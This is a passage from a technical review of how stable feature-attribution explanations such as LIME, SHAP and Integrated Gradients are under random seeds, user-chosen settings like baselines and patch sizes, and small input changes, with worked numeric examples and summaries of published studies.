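where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With 1,000 samples the standard deviation is 0.045, the true gap is only 1.12 times as large, and p is 13 per cent. Two runs disagree about the order when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p), or 23 per cent.

| Samples | One run reverses the order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
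| 250 | 29% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 23% |
| 4,300 | 1% | 2% |

About 3,000 samples are enough for two seeds to agree at least 95 per cent of the time. Cutting reversals to 1 per cent takes about 4,300. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two importances, so if the second were 0.29 instead of 0.25, the same 1 per cent would take about 108,000 samples. No number would be enough if the two importances were exactly equal.

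The weakest assumption is that the two errors are independent. In the loan model, the scores for debt and late payments add up to −28 in every order, so overestimating one means underestimating the other by the same amount. The 13 per cent in the example would rise to 18 per cent if the errors had a correlation of −0.5, and fall to 6 per cent if the correlation were +0.5.

### What repeated runs show

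An early test of LIME found about as much instability as this arithmetic suggests. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used LIME to explain one prediction of a breast cancer classifier 100 times, drawing 1,000 samples and listing five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

More recent results look better. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on US census data with 12 columns and explained its income predictions for 120 people. Between two runs, the median rank correlation was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the median overlap of the top three features was 1.00 for both. As a share of total importance, LIME's score for age changed about five times as much as KernelSHAP's. However, KernelSHAP used 60,000 model evaluations (1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows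 each), while LIME used 5,000.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found much more variation. They ran KernelSHAP five times per case, each time with a fresh background of 100 training rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. These are their results for a transformer network designed for tables:

| Data | Cases | Top feature differs | Top three differ |
|---|---|---|---|
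| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 49% |

The last dataset has only ten features, and the runs covered all 1,024 coalitions, so coalition sampling cannot explain the disagreement there. The choice of background rows can explain it, since using 1,600 rows instead of 100 cut the share of pairs with a different top three from 49 to 19 per cent. The scores changed little in absolute terms, but many were so close together that small changes reordered them. A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation, and on this dataset the explanations of confident predictions were sometimes less stable than the others.

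The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A median top-three overlap of 1.00 means only that at least half of the comparisons matched perfectly, which is also true of all three datasets in the table. Patel also seems to have kept the background rows fixed, which removes the source of error that mattered most on Give Me Some Credit.

Feature rankings for a single case can vary widely between runs. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94 per cent probability of being a bad risk. Across five runs, the loan amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth and the number of existing credits from second to eleventh, and no feature made the top three more than three times. This applicant was an exception. The typical applicant in that dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four runs. But someone who sees only one run can't tell whether an applicant's explanation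 is stable.

More features make explanations less consistent if the number of sampled coalitions stays the same. On heart data with 278 features and 1,024 coalitions, Hwang and colleagues found that the top feature differed in 34 to 38 per cent of pairs and the top three differed in about 80 per cent.

### Text and language models

All of those measurements come from tabular data. On text, LIME usually deletes words and records how the classifier's confidence changes, as *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes. A 30-word sentence has over a billion possible subsets of words, so a few thousand samples cover almost none of them. Text should therefore behave more like the heart data than like a loan application, although this is an extrapolation.

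A language model is another source of randomness, because it can give different answers to the same prompt. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees behind Shapley values assume a deterministic model. If the variation in answers is independent of the random choice of coalitions and adds as much variance, the user needs twice as many samples for the same precision.

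Scoring can also be sensitive to how an answer is worded. *MaxShapley* (2025) studies how much each source contributes to an answer that a search system writes from several sources. The direct approach generates a new answer for every subset of sources, which takes a lot of computation, and has a second language model grade each answer. Two answers that meant the same to human readers received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0, although identical answers received nearly identical grades. A change of wording between runs can therefore look like a large contribution from a source.

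### The remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples, provided the user knows when to stop. Covert and Lee stop when the largest standard error is below a fraction t of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and they suggest t = 0.01. They estimate the standard error from several smaller runs, with almost no extra computation, and can forecast the total number of samples early on. In the worked example, with a lowest score of 0, t = 0.01 would require about 111,000 samples and t = 0.05 about 4,400. This rule limits the error in the scores but does not ensure that features are ranked correctly. Even after 111,000 samples, features with importances of 0.300 and 0.298 would come out reversed in about a third of runs.

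The R and Python package *shapr* (2025) applies the rule to many people at once by taking the median across them. That saves time, but up to half of them may get explanations that have not reached the threshold.

Covert and Lee also found an improvement that takes much less computation: follow each random coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. This cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about nine on average across four datasets, so there seems to be little reason not to use it. Errors from interactions between two features cancel within each pair. The loan model has no other interactions, so paired sampling gives exactly −8 for late payments as soon as there are enough coalitions to fit the formula.

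For LIME, Visani and colleagues propose two indices that measure the problem but don't reduce it. The user runs LIME m times, which takes m times the computation. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. If three runs select {income, debt}, {income, debt} and {income, late payments}, the shares are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the index is 67 per cent. If LIME reports every column, the index is always 100 per cent and therefore uninformative. The Coefficients Stability Index checks whether the coefficients for the same feature are statistically equal. This test is lenient when samples are few, because noisy coefficients are hard to tell apart. With 1,000 samples and the spread from the worked example, coefficients of 0.35 and 0.27 for one feature would count as equal at the usual 5 per cent level.

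S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, builds a test into the selection step. Whenever Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates by their correlations c₁ and c₂ with the part of the output that is still unexplained. It accepts the leader only if

c₁ − c₂ > z · √(2 · (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂) / n)

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two correlations per sample, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and z is 1.645 for a 5 per cent error rate. The factor 2 is there because the test estimates whether a fresh run would agree, and a fresh run has sampling error too. If the test fails, S-LIME calculates how many samples it needs and starts again. With the variances of the worked example and an observed gap of 0.05 after 1,000 samples, it needs about 4,300 samples.

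A near-tie could keep the sampling going for a very long time, so Zhou and colleagues set a maximum sample size. When S-LIME reaches that maximum, it selects a feature without the test. Software should report when this happens, because the ranking is least certain in those cases.

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, from Slack and colleagues, give each score a credible interval, which is a range that contains the score with a stated probability. Hwang and colleagues note that the evaluation of this approach did not examine disagreement between rankings. Readers can easily misjudge a ranking from separate intervals. With 4,300 samples in the worked example, ordinary 95 per cent intervals would be roughly 0.27 to 0.33 and 0.22 to 0.28. Because these overlap, a reader might think either order is about equally likely, but the order is wrong in only 1 per cent of runs. An interval for the difference between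 the two scores would be more useful.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) present tests that limit the probability of an error in the top features or their order. *SHAP@k* (2023) addresses the narrower problem of finding the right set of top features. A guarantee for a whole list requires more samples than one for a single pair. If a list of five features involves five comparisons with gaps of 0.05, and the user wants at most a 1 per cent chance of any error, a simple approach allows 0.2 per cent for each comparison. That raises the requirement from 4,300 samples to about 6,600. A single near-tie raises it far more, and then it is more sensible to report the two features as tied.

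Deterministic variants remove the random draws. When there are few enough features, the cleanest option is to evaluate every coalition. Other variants change what the method calculates. Visani and colleagues describe a version of LIME by Zafar and Khan that uses real training rows instead of random ones. It is stable, but it may approximate the model badly where training rows are scarce. *TokenShapley* (2025) calculates exact values for the words in a language model's context, but it does so with a separate nearest-neighbour model, so the quality of the values depends on how closely that model resembles the original.

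Hwang and colleagues measured how misleading this kind of stability can be. A common shortcut is to use 100 weighted cluster centres of the training data as SHAP's background, which gives results that hardly vary between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those found with the full training data in 89 per cent of comparisons. With random backgrounds, which vary more between runs, they differed in only 6 per cent.

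### Repeatable is not the same as reliable

Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, meaning that the same program will produce it again, but it doesn't make the result reliable. As far as sampling goes, a result is reliable if other seeds would have produced nearly the same one. In the worked example with 1,000 samples, 13 per cent of seeds give the wrong order. A user who happens to fix one of them will get the same wrong order on every run, and the agreement between runs would look like confirmation.

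A fixed seed can also repeat the same error for many people. Suppose a bank explains every application with the same ten random orders, and debt comes before late payments in seven of them. The rejected applicant's late payments then get −11.2 points instead of −8. For every other applicant with debt and late payments, the penalty for late payments is also 40 per cent too large, so averaging over all the bank's customers does not remove the error.

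Patel's study shows that keeping the same seed can make LIME look more stable than it is. Patel replaced people's exact ages with the midpoints of broad age groups and compared LIME's rankings before and after. The median rank correlation was at least 0.986 when the seed stayed the same, but 0.944 when the ages were unchanged and the seeds differed.

A user can also pick a seed that gives the explanation they prefer. If 13 per cent of seeds reverse the order of two features, a user who wants the reversed order has an even chance of finding it within five tries and a 76 per cent chance within ten. Publishing the seed lets an auditor reproduce the result, but the auditor has to try other seeds to find out whether it was typical.

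The extra runs can also be averaged. For KernelSHAP, the average of five runs of 1,000 samples is about as precise as one run of 5,000, and would reduce reversals in the worked example from 13 per cent to 0.6 per cent. The spread between the runs gives an estimate of the remaining error, though five runs may be too few to estimate it well. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability scores for LIME and SHAP changed little with the number of runs, but on one dataset five runs made the features look more clearly separated than they were.

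## Settings chosen by the user

Taking more samples makes results from different seeds more similar, but it doesn't reduce differences caused by the patch size or the baseline. Users have to choose those settings themselves or accept the software's defaults, and they often have no good reason to prefer one value to another.

### Varying one setting at a time

In 2020 Bansal and colleagues published what they call the first thorough study of this problem. They used seven methods and 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four of their image classifiers labelled correctly. The classifiers were two convolutional networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained version of each. Two of the methods, the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, have no settings. For SmoothGrad, occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation, they changed one setting at a time and compared each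 new heatmap with a reference heatmap for the same photograph. They used Integrated Gradients only in a separate test of denoising.

Meaningful Perturbation, a method by Fong and Vedaldi, is like occlusion without a fixed patch. It searches for the smallest region that destroys the classifier's score when blurred. The program starts with a mask m, which says how strongly to blur each pixel, and adjusts it step by step to minimise

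λ · (total size of m) + f(x blurred according to m)

with further terms that keep the mask smooth. The user chooses λ, the blur radius, the number of steps and the starting mask, which may be random.

The table gives the average structural similarity (SSIM) between heatmaps of the same photograph, where 1 means identical. "Adv." marks the adversarially trained classifiers.

| Setting varied | GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet adv. | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 adv. |
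|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 to 800 samples | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion: patch of 52 to 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Occlusion: patch of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME: seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

A test with a tennis ball shows why the patch size matters. Bansal and colleagues placed a ball on a black image of 224 by 224 pixels, once 19 pixels wide and once 84, and tried patches from 5 to 53 pixels wide. For the large ball, the patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank heatmaps. The largest of these hides only about 15 per cent of the ball, so the classifier still recognises it. For the small ball, the highlighted region grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. A 53-pixel patch completely hides a 19-pixel ball at 35 positions along each axis, so the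 heatmap marks a region at least 35 pixels wide if hiding the ball lowers the score. The right patch size depends on the size of whatever the classifier is using, which the user is still trying to find out when choosing the patch.

The number of superpixels has a similar effect in LIME. Superpixels are groups of similar neighbouring pixels that LIME switches on and off together, and all pixels in a group get the same score. On a 224×224-pixel image, each superpixel covers about 1,000 pixels on average if there are 50 of them, and about 330 if there are 150. A map with 50 superpixels can't show that a classifier relied on something as small as an eye.

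Some settings have opposite effects on the heatmaps of two classifiers. A larger blur radius in Meaningful Perturbation made the heatmaps for ResNet-50 sparser and more scattered, but made those for its adversarially trained version smoother and more compact. Adding more noise in SmoothGrad made the heatmaps noisier for ResNet-50 and smoother for the adversarially trained version. A user therefore can't assume that a setting will have the same effect on one model as on another.

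The number of optimisation steps affected the mask because the search did not always settle. On a photograph of a couch, the mask for ResNet-50 looked stable at steps 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at steps 289, 309, 319 and 449. The default is to stop at step 300. For the adversarially trained version, the mask settled after about ten steps.

### Steady averages can hide unsteady heatmaps

Two heatmaps can differ in many pixels and still be equally accurate, so Bansal and colleagues also scored the heatmaps' accuracy in three ways. The localisation error comes from the main-object check described earlier. The deletion score comes from removing the highest-ranked pixels, and the insertion score comes from adding those pixels to a blank image and tracking how quickly the classifier's score rises.

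Changing the patch size by one pixel hardly altered the heatmaps but noticeably changed the localisation errors. The paper's text gives the standard deviation of these errors as about 10 per cent of the mean, but its table shows about 25 per cent for the ordinary classifiers (0.09 on a mean of 0.35 for GoogLeNet and 0.12 on a mean of 0.46 for ResNet-50). The 10 per cent may be the standard deviation itself, which is close to 0.1, rather than its ratio to the mean. Rescaling may explain part of the variation in the errors. The patch moved three pixels at a time, so a 53-pixel patch produces a 58 by 58 grid of values and a 54-pixel patch a 57 by 57 grid, and the program stretches both to the size of the photograph.

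Researchers usually report the average accuracy over a whole dataset, and Bansal and colleagues found that such averages hide much of this instability. When LIME's seed changed, the insertion score of a single photograph varied with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The score goes up for some photographs and down for others, so these changes partly cancel in the average. If they are independent, averaging over 1,735 photographs divides the standard deviation by √1735, or about 42, which leaves only about 0.001.

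Changing the number of superpixels made LIME's insertion scores vary 130.5 times as much as changing its seed did, but Bansal and colleagues calculated both variations from dataset averages, where the effect of the seed almost vanishes. For a typical photograph, the ratio must be far below 130, because the insertion score only ranges from 0 to 1 and the seed alone moves it by 0.04. If the seed's effects are independent across photographs, the typical ratio is at least 130.5/42, or about 3. So the number of superpixels still matters more than the seed, but by a much smaller factor than the published one. The same caution applies to Meaningful Perturbation, where the number of steps caused 74 times as much variation as the seed and the blur radius 16.6 times as much.

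### Stable heatmaps and lookalike models

Across the settings and scores that Bansal and colleagues tested, the accuracy of explanations varied 2.4 times less for the adversarially trained classifiers than for the ordinary ones. The table above has one clear exception. When the patch size varied widely, the heatmaps were less consistent for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 (0.69) than for the ordinary one (0.82). LIME's results were also mixed, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained classifiers became robust to changes in individual pixels but not to the removal of whole regions. The 0.82 may also overstate the consistency of the heatmaps, because blank areas inflate SSIM.

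Smoothing can make heatmaps more stable without retraining the classifier, but it may also make different models' heatmaps look alike. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps of the adversarially trained version. As they raised the number of samples from 0 to 800, the average similarity between the two models' maps rose by up to a factor of 1.4. Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it traces a score back through the network, raised the similarity from 0.24 to 0.38. Averaging Integrated Gradients over more trials also raised the similarity. Bansal and colleagues warn that such maps could give users false confidence that an ordinary classifier is robust.

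A less worrying interpretation is that averaging reveals shapes that both networks rely on. They may share some, since they have the same architecture and label all of these photographs correctly. The experiment can't show which interpretation is right because nobody knows how similar the correct explanations are. But someone who smooths heatmaps until they are stable should also check that they still differ between models that work differently.

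### Settings that change the question

A baseline can change an explanation without introducing any error. Take f = x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 3), where f is 6. From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients follows the line x₁ = 2α, x₂ = 3α. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5 along this line, so x₁ gets 2·1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, so x₂ gets 3·1 = 3. The same calculation from other baselines gives different scores:

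| Baseline | f at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

All three results are exact, and each total is correct for its baseline. With the baseline (2, 0), x₁ gets an attribution of zero because its value is the same at the baseline and the input. The first and last baselines have the same output and the same total, so the user can't choose between them by comparing outputs or totals.

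From the baseline (0, 0), the correct value for each feature is 3, and using more steps in the numerical sum brings the result closer to it. A simple sum gives each feature 2.4 with 5 steps, 2.85 with 20, and 2.985 with 200. The choice of baseline is different, because there is no value that better and better baselines would approach.

The number of steps is an accuracy setting: the method's definition fixes an exact result, and more computation brings the user closer to it. The baseline is a question setting, because each value defines a different quantity. Most of the settings in this section are question settings:

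| Setting | Type | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples, seed, steps in the numerical sum | Accuracy | How close the result is to the method's exact value |
| Baseline | Question | What the input is compared with |
| Patch size, number of superpixels | Question | How much of the input disappears at once |
| Blur radius | Question | What a removed region looks like |
| Neighbourhood width, noise level | Question | How far from the input the model's behaviour still counts |
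| Optimisation steps | Accuracy, in principle | How close the mask is to a minimum |

The number of optimisation steps is an accuracy setting only in principle, because the search may have several minima. Two users can run it until it converges and still get different masks.

Sarpong and Commey list the questions that users answer when they choose these settings, such as "Compared to what?" for the baseline and "Which neighbourhood is local?" for LIME and occlusion. They also include the choice of path from the baseline to the input. In the example, a path from (0, 0) that raises x₁ and then x₂ gives attributions of (0, 6) instead of (3, 3), because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero.

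If the explanation changes with a setting that controls accuracy, the user should increase the computation or report the error. If it changes with a setting that defines the question being asked, both results may be correct, but readers need to know which question the explanation answers.

Even with this distinction, some variation due to question settings is a problem. A user who changes the patch size from 53 to 54 pixels is technically asking a different question, but hardly anyone has a reason to prefer one size to the other. If the main reason given for a prediction depends on such a choice, the user should treat the explanation as uncertain, just as if it depended on the seed.

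### What counts as absent

A baseline is difficult to choose because it has to represent missing information. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a variant of Integrated Gradients, reports that an earlier analysis by Sturmfels and colleagues found that different baselines encode different notions of "missingness". With a black image, which seems a natural baseline for photographs, a black pixel gets a score of zero however much the classifier relies on it. This happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies each score by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a heatmap for a black dog would leave out most of the dog.

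For brain recordings, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses two baselines, a flat signal of zeros and random noise with the same mean and variance as real recordings but without their patterns over time. The flat baseline is used to examine why the model responded to a recording as opposed to silence, and the noise baseline to examine what the recording's structure contributed.

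An average used as a baseline may describe a case that never occurs, even though it can seem neutral. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) discusses this problem for models of physical systems. An explicit baseline makes the question clear, but a mean state that the system never reaches may cause problems for a model trained only on real states. A bank has the same problem if its average applicant has 1.4 late payments, because no real applicant can have that number.

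In language models, each word or part of a word enters as a list of numbers called an embedding, so the baseline is an embedding too. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), which explains a transformer's classifications of text, considers three possible baselines, which are all zeros, the embedding of a mask symbol and the embedding of a padding symbol. It also describes a sequential version that masks one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence in place. For f = x₁·x₂ with zero as the masked value, this version gives each feature a score of 6, because masking either one reduces the output from 6 to zero. The scores add up to 12, twice the value of f.

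A baseline is easier to justify if the model has learned what it means. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask symbol as the baseline for a diffusion language model. Such a model learns by filling in masked words, so the symbol comes to stand for "no information at this position". Autoregressive models, which write text one token after another, have no such symbol and never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information, so their response to a baseline of zeros or padding may be arbitrary.

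*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes another kind of baseline, one on the decision boundary, where a classifier has no preference between classes. This suits a rejected applicant who wants to know what kept her below the threshold, but many different applicants are exactly at the threshold. The applicant from the loan example has 28 points and needs 30. If the baseline is the same applicant with four years in her job instead of three, Integrated Gradients gives −2 to years in the job and 0 to everything else. If the baseline is the same applicant with a debt of about $37,100 instead of $40,000, the whole −2 goes to debt. Morasso and colleagues therefore need a further criterion for choosing among boundary points, and they tested their method only on synthetic data.

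### Neighbourhoods and hidden defaults in tabular models

LIME's neighbourhood width can change the sign of a score as well as its size. In the loan example, late payments scored −15.7 with a narrow neighbourhood and about −8 with a very wide one. Suppose the model also added a flat 10 points for having late payments, an odd rule that it could learn from odd data. The scores would become −5.7 and about +2, so late payments would count against the applicant with the narrow neighbourhood and for her with the wide one.

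In an experiment in *Regional Explanations* (2026), LIME's width was first set to the median distance between data points, a common rule of thumb. Halving it changed the sign of 20 per cent of the coefficients. Some of these changes may come from resampling or involve coefficients close to zero, which can easily change sign. Still, few users would notice anything wrong with either width. *Green LIME* (2025) advises a small width when the model's decision surface is highly non-linear, but notes that a reasonable width is hard to specify without knowing what that surface looks like.

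Some question settings don't look like choices. By default, LIME's software for tables sorts each numerical column into four groups and scores membership of a group. With this option off, it scores the slope. For a 40-year-old, the default describes the effect of being in a certain age group, while the alternative describes the effect of being slightly older. The default fitted the model better in Patel's experiment, but that doesn't help a user who wants to know about the slope. Its median R² (the share of variation that LIME's formula explains) was about 0.62, compared with 0.545 for the alternative.

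These studies test parts of the 2020 findings on newer or different models, usually with one or two settings of a single method. They don't repeat the whole comparison, so the similarity figures for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 may not carry over to transformers or tabular models.

### Defaults, sweeps and averages

A default makes results comparable, but that doesn't make it a good choice. One way to justify a default is to show that it produces better explanations on a standard test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines using ordinary Integrated Gradients and two variants that take a different path from the baseline to the input. It tests them on 500 ImageNet photographs, with a quality score based on inserting and deleting pixels.

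| Method | Black image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each method has a different best baseline, even though the classifier and photographs are the same. The spectral variant's scores vary least, but they are averages over 500 photographs. These averages could stay steady even if individual heatmaps changed a lot, as LIME's heatmaps did when Bansal and colleagues changed the seed.

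Good defaults may not transfer between models either. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) studies methods that trace a prediction back to training examples instead of input features. For one method, raising a regularisation setting from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the quality score. The best settings varied across datasets and models, and changing one setting could alter the effect of another. These results may not hold for feature attribution, but they are a reason to doubt any default tested on only one model.

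A sweep, in which the user runs the method with several defensible values and reports how the explanation changes, is more informative. A full sweep can take many runs, since five settings with three values each require 243. Varying one setting at a time requires only 11 but misses interactions. A reasonable compromise is to vary the settings that define the question together, and to use enough computation that the settings that control accuracy no longer matter. Sweeps are also useful for comparing methods, because changing the settings can change which method scores best.

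Changes in a sweep can only be interpreted by comparing them with changes between seeds. Patel measured both in the age-group experiment, which varied how the data was prepared rather than a setting of the method. With three equally wide groups, KernelSHAP's score for age changed 59 times as much as it did between seeds, and LIME's changed 3.2 times as much. With five groups, LIME's score changed only 0.6 times as much, so someone comparing two single runs could not have distinguished the effect from noise. The median rank correlation never fell below 0.979 for either method, so a user who reported only rankings would have missed the large changes in KernelSHAP's scores.

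Some researchers also use sweeps to choose a setting. The German research centre DFKI describes an approach by Graziani and colleagues, who adjust a setting step by step until the explanations stop changing. This makes sense for accuracy settings but can fail badly for question settings. For the large tennis ball, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all gave the same blank heatmap, so a user looking for a stable region would have found one at those sizes.

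Averaging over settings is the most appealing remedy because it returns a single explanation, but the user still has to choose which settings to include and how much weight to give each one. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, usually drawn from the data. For f = x₁·x₂, averaging over the three baselines in the example gives 1.67 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. These values have a clear meaning as a comparison between the input and a typical baseline. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes Expected Gradients for giving every baseline equal weight, even if it is irrelevant to the input, and proposes weights that depend on the input.

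Averaging scores across baselines can also hide disagreement between them. In the loan example, the applicant's three years in her job score +6 against a baseline of zeros and −4 against the average applicant. The two scores average +1, which suggests that her time in the job hardly mattered. It would be more useful for the bank to choose one comparison and state it in the letter: "Compared with our average applicant, your shorter time in your job lowered your score by 4 points."

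## Small changes to the input

Even with every setting and the seed fixed, a slight change in the input can change the explanation. For example, a scanner might add some noise, or a bank might correct an applicant's debt by a few dollars. This is expected if the model's output changes too, but an explanation can also change almost completely while the prediction stays the same.

### Why explanations jump when predictions don't

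A model that returns the larger of two numbers, f = max(x₁, x₂), shows the effect. Its output is 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). At the first point the output depends only on x₁, so the gradient is (1, 0). At the second it depends only on x₂, so the gradient is (0, 1). The gradients are 1.41 apart, which is 100 times the distance of 0.014 between the inputs.

The cause is a kink along the line x₁ = x₂, where the slope changes abruptly, as it does at the loan model's income cap. Neural networks often have many kinks because a common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

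Other methods react differently to the same kink. The baseline and the replacement value in this table are zero.

| Method | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) | 100 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1, very large n | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 5.6 |
| SHAP | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |

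The Integrated Gradients scores jump because x₁ is larger than x₂ along the whole line from zero to the first input, and smaller along the whole line from zero to the second. SmoothGrad gives x₁ a score of 0.53 at the first input because x₁ is larger in 53 per cent of the noisy copies. The SHAP scores hardly change, since either number alone would produce nearly the full output. All four methods still rank x₁ first for one input and x₂ first for the other, so a bank that reports only the main reason would send two different letters whichever method it used.

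A function without kinks can also have a gradient that changes a lot when the output barely changes, if the function curves sharply. When the input changes by a small step δ, the output changes by about ∇f·δ + ½·δᵀHδ, while the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose the slope in some direction is zero and the curvature is 100. A step of 0.01 in that direction changes the output by only 0.005, but it changes the slope by 1.

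Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this idea into a bound. All inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Between two points on the surface, the direction of the gradient h can change by at most

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d ≤ β · C · d

where d is the distance along the surface, λ is its largest curvature and C depends on the network's weights. The bound holds for networks that use softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU that becomes sharper as β increases. For the ReLU itself, the curvature at a kink is infinite and the bound gives no protection. In the example, the contour f = 1 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), with one of the two inputs on either side, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

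Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) argue in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that the number of input features also matters. Their simplest model applies a curved function g to a weighted sum of the pixels, g(w·x). If every pixel value changes by ε in the least favourable direction, the sum changes by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has about 150,000 values. With equal weights and a weight vector of length 1, Σ|wᵢ| is about 388, so changes of 0.001 per value can change the sum by 0.39. In this model all the scores grow or shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. Changing the ranking requires several such units with different weights.

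### The founding studies

The first studies date from 2017 to 2019 and used classifiers that are now old. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. In one test they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 steps, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They compared heatmaps from the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces a score back through the network by comparing each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Changes chosen to disturb the heatmaps altered them far more, without changing the predicted labels.

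The maps changed less than the 30 per cent overlap suggests. Two unrelated rankings would share only about 2 per cent of their top 1,000 pixels, and the paper's appendix reports that the random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. A person comparing two of these maps by eye might have noticed little difference.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested seven methods with their local Lipschitz estimate, searching near each input for the worst case. They used LIME and SHAP to explain random forests trained on tabular data, and all seven methods to explain a classifier of handwritten digits. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier but not for a small neural network. A larger network gave two nearly identical photographs of a bull mastiff probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their gradient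 maps were very different.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that perturbation-based methods are less stable than gradient-based ones. Some of that difference may come from random sampling. If LIME's scores for one input differ by 0.02 between seeds, two inputs that are 0.001 apart can get a ratio of 20 even if the model treats them identically. But the search may also have missed worse cases for LIME and SHAP, because it tried only 40 nearby inputs for them and 200 for the other methods. The conclusion doesn't always hold, since SHAP is perturbation-based and has the lowest ratio in the table above.

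Dombrowski and colleagues found that someone can deliberately give an image a heatmap of their choice by making tiny changes to the image. They tested six explanation methods on 100 ImageNet images each, using the network VGG-16. In one example, a photograph of a dog got the heatmap of a photograph of a cat. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results. Ordinary noise would hardly ever produce the chosen heatmap, so the result matters mainly where the person who supplies the image has a reason to manipulate the explanation.

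### Realistic noise and tabular data

More recent studies use changes that could plausibly happen by accident. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on medical images, including photographs of skin lesions. They lowered the contrast, compressed the files as JPEGs, or added speckle noise. The table shows how lower contrast affected the explanations for the skin images. Grad-CAM++ produces a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer, and SSIM measures how similar the heatmaps are before and after the change.

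| Classifier | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, low contrast | Grad-CAM++ SSIM | SmoothGrad SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 90% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92% | 91% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 91% | 91% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt | 93% | 93% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Many of the heatmaps changed even though accuracy hardly did. Grad-CAM++ seems more robust for three of the classifiers and SmoothGrad for ConvNeXt, so a hospital can't choose a method based on tests of a different network. The ranking also depends on the measure. For VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ has the higher SSIM, but the Euclidean distance between its heatmaps is almost four times as large as for SmoothGrad (23.1 against 6.0).

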